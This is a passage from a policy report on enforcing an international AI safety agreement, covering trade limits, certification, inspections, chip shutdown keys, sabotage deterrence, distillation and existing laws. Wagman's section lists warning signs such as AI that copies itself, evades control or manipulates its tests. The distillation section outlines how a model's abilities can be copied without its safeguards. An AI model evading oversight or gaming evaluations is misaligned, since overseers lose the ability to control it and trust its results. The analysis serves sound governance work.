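Trager and colleagues suggest that, after some lead time, a state should have to write the trade limits into its own law to be certified. Suppose that B is certified and C is outside the agreement. B's hospitals would save $50 million a year by buying from C, and B's AI firms earn $200 million a year from sales to other members. Without the rule, B could allow the purchases and hope that nobody organises a response. Under the rule, B would lose its certificate for allowing them. The other members would then have to close their markets to B's firms or lose their own certificates, so B would give up $200 million a year in sales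 to save $50 million.

Punishing a violator normally requires states to act together, but under this rule trade with the violator stops unless they agree to change the rules. Trager and colleagues report that a similar requirement has worked well in some areas of shipping.

The rule is weaker against a member that exports no AI, because that member would lose access to chips and models but not sales. The certifying body also has to be willing to find a member in breach, which is harder when the member is powerful.

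The whole agreement could also collapse if a member with a large market left. Suppose the other members make up 45% of Country D's market, and D's firms have the same costs as C's. For every $100 of sales, D's firms earn $20 inside the agreement and would earn $16.50 outside it. If a member with 25% of D's market then leaves, the remaining members make up only 20%, and D's firms would earn $24 outside. If D leaves as well, the market inside the agreement shrinks further for the remaining members.

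Trager and colleagues warn that the exit of even one or a few key markets could set off such a cascade. The agreement might then collapse, or weaken to one that only asks states to enforce the limits. The rule would also require the remaining members to cut their AI trade with the state that left, just when that trade was worth the most to them. The rule therefore suits a group whose largest members are firmly committed. Starting with it takes more political will, although leaders could at least tell voters that the agreement was serious.

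### Evidence from ozone, tuna, aviation and banking

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most encouraging precedent. Its members agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and aerosols and damaged the ozone layer. They restricted CFC trade with non-members and threatened to ban products made with CFCs. Dugoua (2021) reports that production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade. Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* notes that only 46 countries ratified the protocol at first, but these included all the major producers. Every country had ratified it by 2009.

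It is harder to show that the trade limits were responsible, because developing countries also got money, technical help and more time to phase out CFCs (until 2010, compared with 1996 for rich countries). *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023) found few rigorous studies of the protocol's effects. It also found that countries with more trade agreements ratified the protocol's later amendments faster, especially if those agreements mentioned ozone-depleting substances.

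The Montreal Protocol also had an advantage that an AI agreement may lack. Companies developed profitable substitutes for CFCs, so states soon had little to gain by staying out, and some companies that had opposed the protocol later lobbied to strengthen it. A state that wants the most powerful AI in the world has no such substitute for it.

A broader study, *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, covers 647 environmental agreements from 1945 to 2015. After controlling for each agreement's length and age, it finds that each additional type of trade restriction is associated with about 15% more states joining later. Provisions that make trade easier have no clear effect. The correlation with trade restrictions may not be causal, because negotiators may be more willing to include them when they already expect more states to join. The study also notes that earlier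 research disputes whether trade restrictions drew countries into the Montreal Protocol.

Its account of tuna fishing shows how the pressure can work. Members of the Atlantic tuna convention restricted imports of tuna caught by ships registered in non-member countries. The shipowners pressed their governments to join, and Belize, Honduras, Panama and others reformed their fisheries and joined. An AI firm shut out of foreign markets would have a similar motive to press its government, provided it could afford to comply.

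In aviation, the US backs ICAO's standards with its own safety ratings, which can shut a country's airlines out of the American market. In 2015 the UK stopped flights to and from Sharm el Sheikh in Egypt after a Russia-bound charter flight crashed soon after leaving the airport. Trager and colleagues note that other countries may consider such a decision when making their own.

They also report that accidents in civil aviation fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although the number of passengers rose many thousandfold. This is evidence that the system as a whole works, but it doesn't show how much the US ratings contributed, because aircraft and training improved too. The threat of a ban from American airports is also weak for a country whose airlines don't fly there.

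In banking, FATF warns foreign banks about countries with weak controls on money laundering by putting those countries on a "grey list". Trager and colleagues report that 36% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2012 and 76% in 2022. Some of that increase might have happened without the list, and it is hard to measure whether money laundering has fallen. A better test of either the list or the aviation ratings would compare countries that narrowly failed with similar countries that narrowly passed.

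### What the climate-club model adds

Nordhaus models whether penalties could overcome free-riding on climate change, where voluntary treaties have failed. Members of his proposed climate club set a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He divides the world into 15 regions and tests 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff.

With no tariff, no region joins. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a 3% tariff achieves all the possible gains from cooperation. At $50, a 5% tariff achieves nearly all of them. At $100, even a 10% tariff fails to bring everyone in, because many countries would rather pay the tariff than cut emissions so much.

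In one example, all the other rich countries have joined at $25 and the US is deciding whether to follow. By joining, the US would lose $8.2 billion a year if there were no tariff, but gain $44.1 billion if there were a 4% tariff.

Most of that gain is the $36.7 billion the US would collect in tariffs on the remaining outsiders. Without this revenue, the US would gain only $7.4 billion by joining the climate club. A ban on uncertified AI would raise no revenue, so an AI regime needs either larger rewards for members or a harsher penalty on outsiders than these low tariffs suggest.

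Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate. In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) allow for retaliation in a more detailed model with 18 industries, and look for the highest carbon price that would still bring every country into the club.

| Founding members | Highest carbon price | Cut in global emissions | Share of the ideal cut |
|---|---|---|---|
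| EU and US | $53 a tonne | 18.6% | About 45% |
| EU, US and China | $89 a tonne | 28.0% | 68% |

If the EU starts alone, the club achieves 33% of the ideal cut. In all three cases every country joins, so nobody has to impose the penalties. Larger founders can demand more because outsiders have more trade to lose.

These predictions assume that governments act rationally, and they haven't been tested on a real club of this kind. The models also use penalties on trade in general, while Trager and colleagues would restrict only AI and its inputs. Wider penalties could change the result for Country C, which valued staying out at $4 billion a year. If members make up half of C's AI market, the import ban costs C $1.5 billion. If C also sells them $200 billion of other goods, a tariff that cost its exporters 1.5% of those sales would add $3 billion. The total would be $4.5 billion, so C would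 do better to join. But members would risk a trade war over products unrelated to AI.

### The United States, China and everyone else

The US and China both have large home markets that outsiders cannot close, and both may think that staying ahead is worth far more than the profits from AI exports. They resemble the state in the example above that values its freedom at 40% of revenue, so market access alone probably won't persuade them to join.

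Chips don't fully solve this problem. A group without the US could include Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which together control much of the chip supply chain, but these countries depend on American trade and protection. China is more vulnerable to losing access to chips. It is trying to replicate each step in making the best ones, but MIRI describes its progress as slow. A credible offer of chips could matter to China, but the threat of withholding them has less force because the US already restricts its supply.

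The American and Chinese governments would need to join mainly because they think an agreement is better than a race, as in the race model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and notes that the incentives to sign may depend heavily on this gap. Trade could make an agreement more attractive to both governments, but it could hardly replace their own interest in it.

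If the US, China and the EU were all members, joining would usually benefit smaller states economically, even those whose governments had no strong views about AI risk. Most AI exporters outside those three would sell well over a third of their output to members, and they would also need the members' chips.

If only one of the two leaders joined, the other could offer outsiders chips, models and customers without requiring any tests. A small state might then choose the leader it traded with more. The two leaders' incentives would partly cancel out, and the world could end up with two markets with different standards.

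Other countries need not wait for the United States and China. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could begin and expand later, and that the group might make a broad agreement easier to reach. Middle-sized economies could develop the tests, certify one another and offer a ready-made market. But their results are unlikely to match the Montreal Protocol's, because its first members included all the main producers.

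### Whether trade law allows these limits

Trager and colleagues think the trade limits are compatible with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), at least on first inspection, though they acknowledge that lawyers still debate whether existing trade law applies to AI. The WTO's agreements on goods and services let a country restrict trade to protect life or health, as long as it doesn't discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a disguise for protecting its own firms. They also make exceptions for essential security interests. A separate agreement on technical barriers favours rules based on international standards, which an international AI body could supply.

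The members might still have to show that their limits are necessary. WTO panels consider four things:

- how important the interest is that the measure protects
- how much the measure contributes to protecting it
- how much it restricts trade
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available

Preventing a catastrophe would easily count as important. Trager and colleagues expect the limits to pass the whole test if they effectively reduce the risks, but much depends on their design.

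Alternatives to a ban could be a problem for a regime that certifies states. Suppose a careful firm in Country C submits its model to Country A's testers and passes every test. The ban would still exclude the model because C has no certificate. C could argue that accepting the test result was an obvious alternative. The members could reply that they can't tell from a test whether the firm will later change the model, or whether C's government would stop it from doing so. Allowing international inspectors to certify individual firms in C would strengthen the members' legal case, but it would also remove some of the pressure on C's government to join.

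The ban would be easiest to defend for products that run an uncertified model. It would be harder to defend for the car that such a model helped to design, because trade rules usually concern the final product and only arguably extend to how it was made. A tariff on all of C's exports would be the strongest economic penalty, but probably the hardest to justify on health or safety grounds, because it would make AI safer only by putting pressure on C.

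### Whether the limits would protect the leaders

States that are behind in AI may see such an agreement as a way to keep them behind. The leading states would write the standard, control the chips and decide who could buy them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* acknowledges that critics could attack its proposed chip agreement, as they do the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for unfairly dividing the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and states that are not.

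A conformity rule is fairer than that treaty in principle, because any state can qualify and the leaders have to pass the same tests. In practice, it would burden small companies more. If a safety case costs $20 million to prepare, a company with $10 billion in sales would spend 0.2% of its revenue on it, while one with $100 million in sales would spend 20%. If the smaller company had a 30% profit margin, it would lose two thirds of its profit. The leaders could also choose tests that suit their own models.

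Two climate proposals demand less of some countries than of others. In Iverson (2024), the US and the EU set a carbon price, and countries in a second tier have to match only a fixed fraction of it to avoid tariffs. In the model, this achieves about a third of the ideal cut in emissions, four and a half times what countries would cut without coordination. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) would give developing countries with low emissions a later deadline, lower tariffs if they stayed out, and access to funds if they joined. The largest emitters would get neither the later deadline nor the lower tariffs.

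There is also some evidence that concessions attract members. In the study of 647 environmental agreements, more states later joined those that offered funding, technical help or easier terms for developing countries.

Climate proposals can set lower targets for poor countries because smaller emissions cuts still help. An AI agreement can't relax its safety standards in the same way, because a dangerous AI system is just as dangerous when a poor country builds it. Its concessions should instead cover things like fees, staff, compute and the time allowed to set up a regulator. For example, a small state could have five years to build its own testing institute, as long as international testers examined any frontier model trained there in the meantime.

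## Responding to violations and to states that stay out

Country C may refuse every inducement to join, and a country that joins may break its promises. Suppose a whistleblower reports that Country A, where Heron's maker is based, is secretly training a much stronger model. The other members would then have to confront one of the most powerful states in the agreement.

### Why the strongest states are the hardest to punish

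A national regulator can fine a company and rely on the courts and the police if the company refuses to pay. Nobody has that kind of authority over the United States or China. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise military action, but both countries are permanent members and can veto any such decision, including one aimed at themselves.

A state that is thinking of cheating can expect an average penalty of

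chance of detection × chance that others then act × size of the penalty

If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a violation by a powerful state, but the other members have only a 20% chance of acting on it, the state can expect 18% of the full penalty. To deter the state, the full penalty would have to be more than five and a half times the gain from cheating. Perfect detection would raise the expected penalty only to 20% of the full one, while doubling the chance that the other members act would raise it to 36%. Better inspections may therefore do less to deter a powerful state than greater willingness to act among the other members.

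The British think tank Chatham House (2026) judged in March that politics makes binding, enforceable coordination on many aspects of AI "close to impossible" for now. It argues that the US sees no reason to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate on its own, and that China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential model weights and training methods. Chatham House thinks lasting rules may come only after a crisis. Its point about China is weaker if inspectors can use sealed hardware that checks a model without revealing the weights, but that hardware is not yet secure enough for rivals to rely on.

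When one of two equally powerful states violates an agreement, the usual penalty is that the other stops complying too. Wasil and colleagues describe this happening with New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. In January 2023 the US reported that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections. Russia suspended its participation the next month, and in June the US revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Neither could make the other open its bases, but both said they would keep to the warhead limits. Such restraint can last for a while without inspections, although each side becomes less sure that the other is complying.

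### A ladder of responses

The members need several responses of increasing severity, so that they don't have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

| Response | Who acts | How fast | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Any member | Days | The state stalls |
| Challenge inspection | International inspectors | A day or two | The state hides evidence, or inspectors learn secrets |
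| Suspended certificate | The certifying body | Days or weeks | Honest firms suffer, and powerful states escape |
| Sanctions | Member governments | Months or years | Members trade in secret, or the target retaliates |
| Disabling licensed chips | Several key-holders together | Minutes to weeks | A mistake shuts down hospitals |
| Sabotage or force | Individual states | Hours for a strike, longer for covert work | War |

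A query is a request for the state to explain an apparent inconsistency. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an answer. An AI agreement could reasonably allow five, since a secret training run might take only two months. Many inconsistencies will have innocent explanations, so queries should be routine and private.

In a challenge inspection, inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. MIRI's proposed rules for a halt on superintelligence would give them access within 24 hours. Thousands of chips are hard to remove in a day, but someone could delete a model in minutes, so inspectors should look mainly at the hardware.

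The voting rule for approving inspections matters as much as the deadline. If a council that included the US and China had to agree unanimously, either could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. Even so, no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing and invite retaliation. Inspections would be easier to use if a yearly quota of them required no accusation.

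Suspending A's certificate would require other members to stop trading in AI with A, under the rule that makes their own certificates depend on observing the trade limits. If A is their largest market, they may prefer to change the rule. A suspension that covered only new models would be easier to carry out and would leave Heron running in the hospitals.

Sanctions can reach beyond AI, for example by freezing assets. But they are slow, partly because each government has to apply them through its own law. The UN first imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme in 2006, and the deal that limited the programme came in 2015.

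Chips could also be built to require a new digital licence every few weeks and to stop working if the key-holders refused to renew it. This could interrupt a secret run, but only on chips that have the feature and whose owner has not disabled it. The key-holders could also shut down another country's computers, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that several parties should have to approve any shutdown.

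For example, suppose four states other than the accused hold keys, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly voting to disable the chips. If any one of them could act alone, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be 34%. If three had to agree, it would be about 0.4%, assuming they judged independently. Allies often don't, so the keys should go to states from different camps. A state that makes its own chips may refuse to build in the switch.

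Harsher responses include cyberattacks, seizures and military strikes. MIRI would allow these as a last resort against any member or non-member moving towards superintelligence. The agreement should state that ordinary violations, such as a late test report, will never lead to these responses.

### Acting on ambiguous findings

Most suspicious findings, such as an odd power reading or a mismatch in a repeated training step, will prove nothing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues suggest five responses, starting with the mildest:

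- asking for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts
- investigating the suspicious site or staff more intensively
- using more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows, such as letting outsiders read secret code
- demanding that some or all of the state's AI data centres shut down during the investigation
- imposing part of a penalty, or threatening to

How strongly to respond to a suspected violation depends on how likely the violation is and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose 5% of sites hide a violation, and a check flags 90% of those and 10% of honest sites. A flagged site has only a 32% chance of hiding a violation, because honest sites are much more common. If a second, independent check also flags the site, the chance rises to 81%, and a third independent flag raises it to 97%.

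Let *L* be the harm that a response prevents if the violation is real, and *W* the harm that it does if the state is innocent. The response is worthwhile when the chance of a violation is above

*W* / (*W* + *L*)

The table uses invented values of *W* and sets *L* at 100.

| Response | Harm if the state is innocent | Chance of a violation needed | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week shutdown | 10 | 9% | One |
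| Sanctions | 50 | 33% | Two |
| Missile strike | 900 | 90% | Three |

Further checks take time, however. If each took three weeks, the third result would arrive after 63 days, but the secret run in the earlier example needed only 58. A temporary shutdown would pause any such run while the members collect more evidence. It works only for data centres they know about, and it is expensive, so they could agree beforehand to compensate a state that turned out to be innocent. They could also let technical staff order a shutdown immediately, subject to a later vote. MIRI's draft has a similar rule for changes to its compute thresholds, which can take effect immediately for 30 days unless the council objects.

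Partial penalties deal with a state that keeps the evidence against it just short of proof. Such a state might fail to account for 6 million chip-hours every month and blame faulty meters each time. If it had to give up the same number of chip-hours the following month, it would gain nothing by doing this repeatedly.

A state could also keep the evidence ambiguous by turning inspectors away. The agreement should therefore treat refusing an inspection as a violation in itself, as nuclear inspectors do when a state obstructs their work.

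### What happened when cases reached the Security Council

The nuclear system has the longest record of handling suspected violations. UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) describes the process. The IAEA first lets the state explain any inconsistency. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the agency's board can cut off technical help, demand the return of materials or suspend the state's membership rights. Its main enforcement tool is reporting the state to the Security Council, but in practice the board decides whether to do so.

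By 2020 the board had dealt with eight cases of non-compliance. None of the states involved had the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access, in force at the time. The protocol may discourage cheating, or states that plan to cheat may avoid it. Either explanation is a reason to make wide access compulsory in an AI agreement.

The board referred North Korea to the Council in 1993, after inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. The Council urged it to cooperate but imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon. By then the country had announced that it was leaving the treaty. Much of the world has since imposed severe sanctions, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons.

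Syria's case shows how much enforcement depends on the Council's permanent members. In 2011 the IAEA referred Syria to the Council over a suspected secret reactor, and the Council took no action. Two years later, the US and Russia agreed that Syria should give up its chemical weapons. The Council backed the agreement, and Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But Syria kept using chemical weapons, and in 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects for such weapons, could do little more than suspend some of Syria's rights as a member.

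A penalty gives a state a reason to comply only if the penalty ends when the state complies. Iran's first referral, in 2006, led to sanctions and eventually to the 2015 deal. Wasil and colleagues write that, according to the IAEA, Iran kept to the deal at first. After the US withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, Iran began to reduce its compliance.

In June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in violation, and Israel and the US attacked its nuclear sites. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) reports that inspectors have had no access to key facilities since. The board referred the case to the Council on 9 September 2026, 15 months after its finding. Of the board's 35 members, 23 voted in favour, and China, Russia and Niger voted against (IntelliNews). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) considers UN sanctions unlikely because China and Russia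 can veto them. Because the referral came during a US war with Iran (CTV News), its effect on Iran's behaviour would be hard to isolate.

An AI agreement could report violations to the Security Council, but it should not depend on the Council. The certifying body needs some penalties it can impose itself, such as suspending a certificate or stopping chip deliveries. Fifteen months would also be much too slow.

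### Which treaties achieve their aims

These cases are famous partly because they went wrong. A broader 2022 review of 224 studies covered treaties on trade, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that they and their colleagues found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The others had no measurable effect overall, and some may have done harm.

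In treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design choice that showed promise. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. An agreed evaluation regime would rely heavily on audits and published findings, so it would resemble the treaties that didn't work if nothing happened to a state that failed an audit.

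The review does not prove that adding penalties makes a treaty effective, because governments may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply. Treaties may also have effects that nobody has measured well, and Poirier and Hoffman want more and better studies. The review covers only treaties among three or more countries, so it leaves out the arms treaties between the US and Russia, which are the closest precedents for a deal between the US and China.

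It also found larger effects in studies that measured from a treaty's signing than in those that measured from its later entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may change governments' behaviour more than the legal obligation does. Smaller negotiating groups also seemed to do better, perhaps because large ones weaken the text until everyone can accept it. Both findings are reasons to start with a few states that are willing to include penalties.

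### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang argue that the major powers already deter one another from seizing control through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

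If one state tries to build a superintelligence, its rivals have reason to stop it, because they would be threatened whether it succeeds or loses control. They could begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt the training data or make the chips fail. If that did not work, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling systems or power plants and, in the worst case, bomb the data centre. A state that expects these attacks has little reason to start the project.

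Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as an alternative to a voluntary halt. They think a treaty without verification would be "toothless", and that states will break treaties unless somebody threatens force. MAIM needs no long negotiations because rivals only have to recognise that they are vulnerable.

But the threat of sabotage could also support an agreement. It gives states leverage to demand inspections, and a state that wants to avoid sabotage has reason to accept them. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades and hope that better verification will eventually let states build more capable AI safely.

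The critics doubt that the standoff would be stable. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that rivals must be able to see and damage each other's projects. Security would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists and thieves but poor enough to let in foreign spies. This narrow range could disappear if training spread across many small sites. They rate the risk of war under this strategy as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium.

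*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better monitoring and cyber defences could make secret sabotage impossible. States could then threaten only missile attacks, which would be much more dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that bombing is probably unnecessary, and that states can limit the danger by making their escalation steps clear and building data centres far from cities. They also think few states would bury a project to protect it, because an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build and bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars.

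Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which helps to disguise sabotage. The same unpredictability creates another danger, that a state might blame a rival for a failure caused by an ordinary bug and strike back.

It is also unclear which projects would justify an attack. From outside, a data centre used to train a dangerous model may look like one used to answer customers' questions. An agreed evaluation regime could help by defining the dangerous capabilities and letting inspectors check for them. Without such a definition, each state would set its own limit and might not tell its rivals what it was.

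Iran's experience suggests that force and inspection are hard to combine. The attacks damaged nuclear sites, but the inspectors lost access and now know less about what remains. This problem would be worse with AI, because a bomb can destroy the chips while a copy of the model survives elsewhere. Sabotage makes sense only as a last resort, when the members have strong evidence of an imminent catastrophe and no slower measure would work in time.

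### Released weights and copied abilities

Every response on the ladder works only if somebody can still stop the system. If Heron runs on its maker's servers, the regulator can suspend its certificate and the company can switch it off the same day. If the company has published the weights, thousands of people may have copies, and nobody has a list of who they are. The regulator can order websites to remove the file, but existing copies will keep working, and users can pass on altered versions under new names. The members therefore need to apply their strictest test before an open-weight release, because they cannot correct a mistake afterwards.

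Even a government that wants to restrict such models may find that its own firms depend on them. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) lists American companies that use Chinese models, including the coding tool Cursor, the delivery company DoorDash and the legal services firm Harvey. Airbnb reportedly uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. MacCarthy cites an analyst who says Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that offers developers many models.

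OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and may care more than most about price, so the share for American business as a whole could be lower. The figure still shows that a ban would be costly, because firms would have to replace models that already work and often pay more for the substitutes. The US Defense Department and some other agencies have banned Chinese models from their own systems, which is easier because the government decides what it buys. A ban on private use would require inspectors to find out which model each company was running on its own computers.

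China has its own reasons to limit open release. MacCarthy reported in July that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed, partly because it feared the US could use them to attack Chinese networks. If both governments worry that their best models could help the other side, they could agree on a limit for open release more easily than on many other rules.

Distillation, or copying a model's abilities by training on its outputs, weakens border controls even when the weights stay secret. Suppose a company in Country C collects 10 million answers from Heron, each 1,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments developers charge for). At $10 per million tokens, the answers would cost $100,000. If the company used 1,000 accounts, it would ask only 10,000 questions from each, and each account might look like an ordinary customer's. No chips or weights would cross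 a border, and the copy might have much of Heron's ability without its safeguards.

The US has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models, Associated Press reported in September. China replied that the US was trying to create a monopoly. Blocking access by country is unlikely to stop such copying. American AI companies officially exclude users in China, but MacCarthy notes that many Chinese researchers reach the companies' models through foreign intermediaries.

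To slow the copying of their models, developers can check customers' identities, limit the number of questions they ask, and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. These measures also inconvenience honest users. The copier still needs chips to train its model, so chip controls help too, though less than they do against ordinary training. Members of the agreement should assume that an ability available to the public will eventually reach states outside it.

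### Wagman's brakes without trust

Shlomit Wagman used to lead the risk group of FATF, the body that fights money laundering. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes an agreement for which the two countries would only have to agree on the catastrophes neither wants, such as AI that copies itself, evades control or helps someone make a biological weapon. They would not have to trust each other or share values.

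The two countries would agree in advance on warning signs rather than negotiate a general speed limit. Examples of such signs are AI doing much more AI research on its own or trying harder to manipulate its tests. If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than the safeguards, specified steps in development would slow or stop. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. The aim is to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice.

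Agreeing on the response beforehand is the best part of the proposal, because governments would otherwise have to negotiate in the middle of an emergency. It also asks less of them than a complete standard for safe AI would. But the signs must appear early enough. If a measured ability doubles every *d* months, and it takes *t* months to confirm the reading and apply the brake, the warning level should be no higher than

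dangerous level × 2^(−*t* / *d*)

METR's November review of Anthropic's risk report appeared 16 weeks after the date it covered. If an ability doubled every 16 weeks and confirming a measurement of it also took 16 weeks, the brake would have to begin at half the dangerous level. If confirmation took 32 weeks, the brake would have to begin at a quarter of that level. Developers would probably object to stopping so early, so faster evaluation would make the agreement more acceptable as well as safer.

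Several of the signs are also hard to verify from outside. Inspectors could notice a large increase in computing power, but they would need a company's internal records to tell how much of its research was being done by AI. Wagman supports Amodei's plan to place evaluators inside companies, but recognises that this does not show the US government what is happening in China.

The proposal is less specific about who would impose the costs. In *The Pope and Anthropic agree* (May 2026), Wagman argues that finance is a better model than nuclear arms control because private firms build AI on commercial infrastructure, much as private banks move money around the world. Panels of experts from governments and companies would assess both states and firms by results. Those that complied would gain trust and market access, and those that didn't would face rising costs. Wagman considers a deal between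 the US and China essential, but thinks only a larger group such as the G20 could keep up the pressure.

Financial pressure works well against a small country because foreign banks can refuse its business at little cost, but few banks could afford to refuse American or Chinese business. The main deterrent for the United States or China would be that the other could end its own restraint and resume the race. The proposal therefore still depends on both governments preferring restraint to a race. If they do, it gives them a practical way to act on that preference without trusting each other, but it can't force restraint on a leading country that expects to win.

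### What enforcement can do about a determined holdout

If the holdout is the US or China, the other members can restrict trade, withhold whatever parts of the chip supply chain they control and keep monitoring it. These measures might delay the country or persuade it to negotiate, but they can't reliably stop it. Threatening sabotage would be most dangerous in this case, because the target could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

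The members of an agreement have much more power over a smaller state if they include both leaders in AI, the US and China. They could withhold chips and rented computing power, and could also threaten to disrupt a dangerous project, as MIRI proposes. Scher and colleagues expect that without global enforcement, the next country would catch up with the US and China in a couple of years.

Waiting does not clearly benefit the members, even if the chip controls work. Suppose a holdout has 100,000 AI chips, loses 20% of them a year and can't replace them. After three years it has 51,200 left. If training efficiency triples every year and the holdout benefits fully, those chips can do the same training as about 1.4 million could at the start. If it is cut off from foreign research and improves its methods by only 20% a year, they can do the same training as about 88,000 could.

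MIRI wants to restrict research for this reason, and thinks a state with few chips would need many years to overcome the members' advantage on its own. An agreed evaluation regime would let research continue, and much of it would spread through publications, open-weight models and people who change jobs. Enforcement would then mainly give the members time to repair software that a copied model might attack, screen orders for dangerous DNA and prepare for a holdout that eventually succeeds.

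## Judging existing laws, accords and talks against a full regime

Existing laws, company promises and diplomatic talks already provide parts of an agreed evaluation regime. A drafter can find the missing parts by asking six questions about each: what standard it sets, who tests the systems, how others verify compliance, who certifies the result, what outsiders lose, and what happens after a breach.

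### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is binding and treats high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, much like other regulated products. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on data, accuracy, human oversight and other matters. The provider then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. Providers do the assessment themselves for most uses, but an independent "notified body" does it for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices.

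The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. There is little experience of how well the duties work.

General-purpose models have separate rules. These are not conformity rules, because a provider can release a model without a certificate or anyone's approval. Since August 2025, the provider of a new model that poses systemic risk has had to evaluate it, try to defeat its safeguards, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

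In August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The power to withdraw a model probably matters more than the fine. For example, a company with $30 billion in annual revenue would face a fine of at most $900 million. If releasing a model three months early earned it an extra $1 billion, the fine would not deter it, even if it were certain to be fined. A quick withdrawal would take away most of the extra earnings.

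The Act does not apply to military systems, and it largely exempts research and testing before release. It also regulates companies and products rather than governments, so a careful company from a holdout state can sell in Europe. This is fairer to the company than jurisdictional certification, but it puts no direct pressure on the company's government to join an agreement.

### China's rules for public AI services

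China's binding rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment, and its provider must file details with the cyberspace regulator before launch. In practice, these requirements apply to most public chatbots.

Technical requirements from 2024 set the pass marks for the assessment. The assessor samples at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones.

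This is closer to a conformity rule than Europe's treatment of general-purpose models, because a chatbot that fails can't open to the public. But the test mainly covers unlawful or politically unacceptable content, discrimination, and personal data. A 90% pass mark may be reasonable for insults or factual errors, but it would be far too low for weapons, because a model could give usable instructions in 20 of 1,000 answers and still pass.

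The regulator can warn a provider that breaks the rules, order it to correct the fault or suspend it. It can also have a foreign service blocked. But the rules exempt AI that a company or laboratory uses without offering it to the public. Heron, the hypothetical hospital model, might be exempt if hospitals used it only for internal administration.

### Voluntary promises from Bletchley to the White House

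In November 2023, 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU signed a declaration on AI risks at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. A smaller group of governments, without China, then agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test models before and after release.

The testing arrangement set no pass mark, and companies faced no penalty for refusing access to their models. But it helped make government testing normal, and the British and American institutes later tested some models before release.

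The White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks more of companies, but it is also voluntary. Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

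- internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

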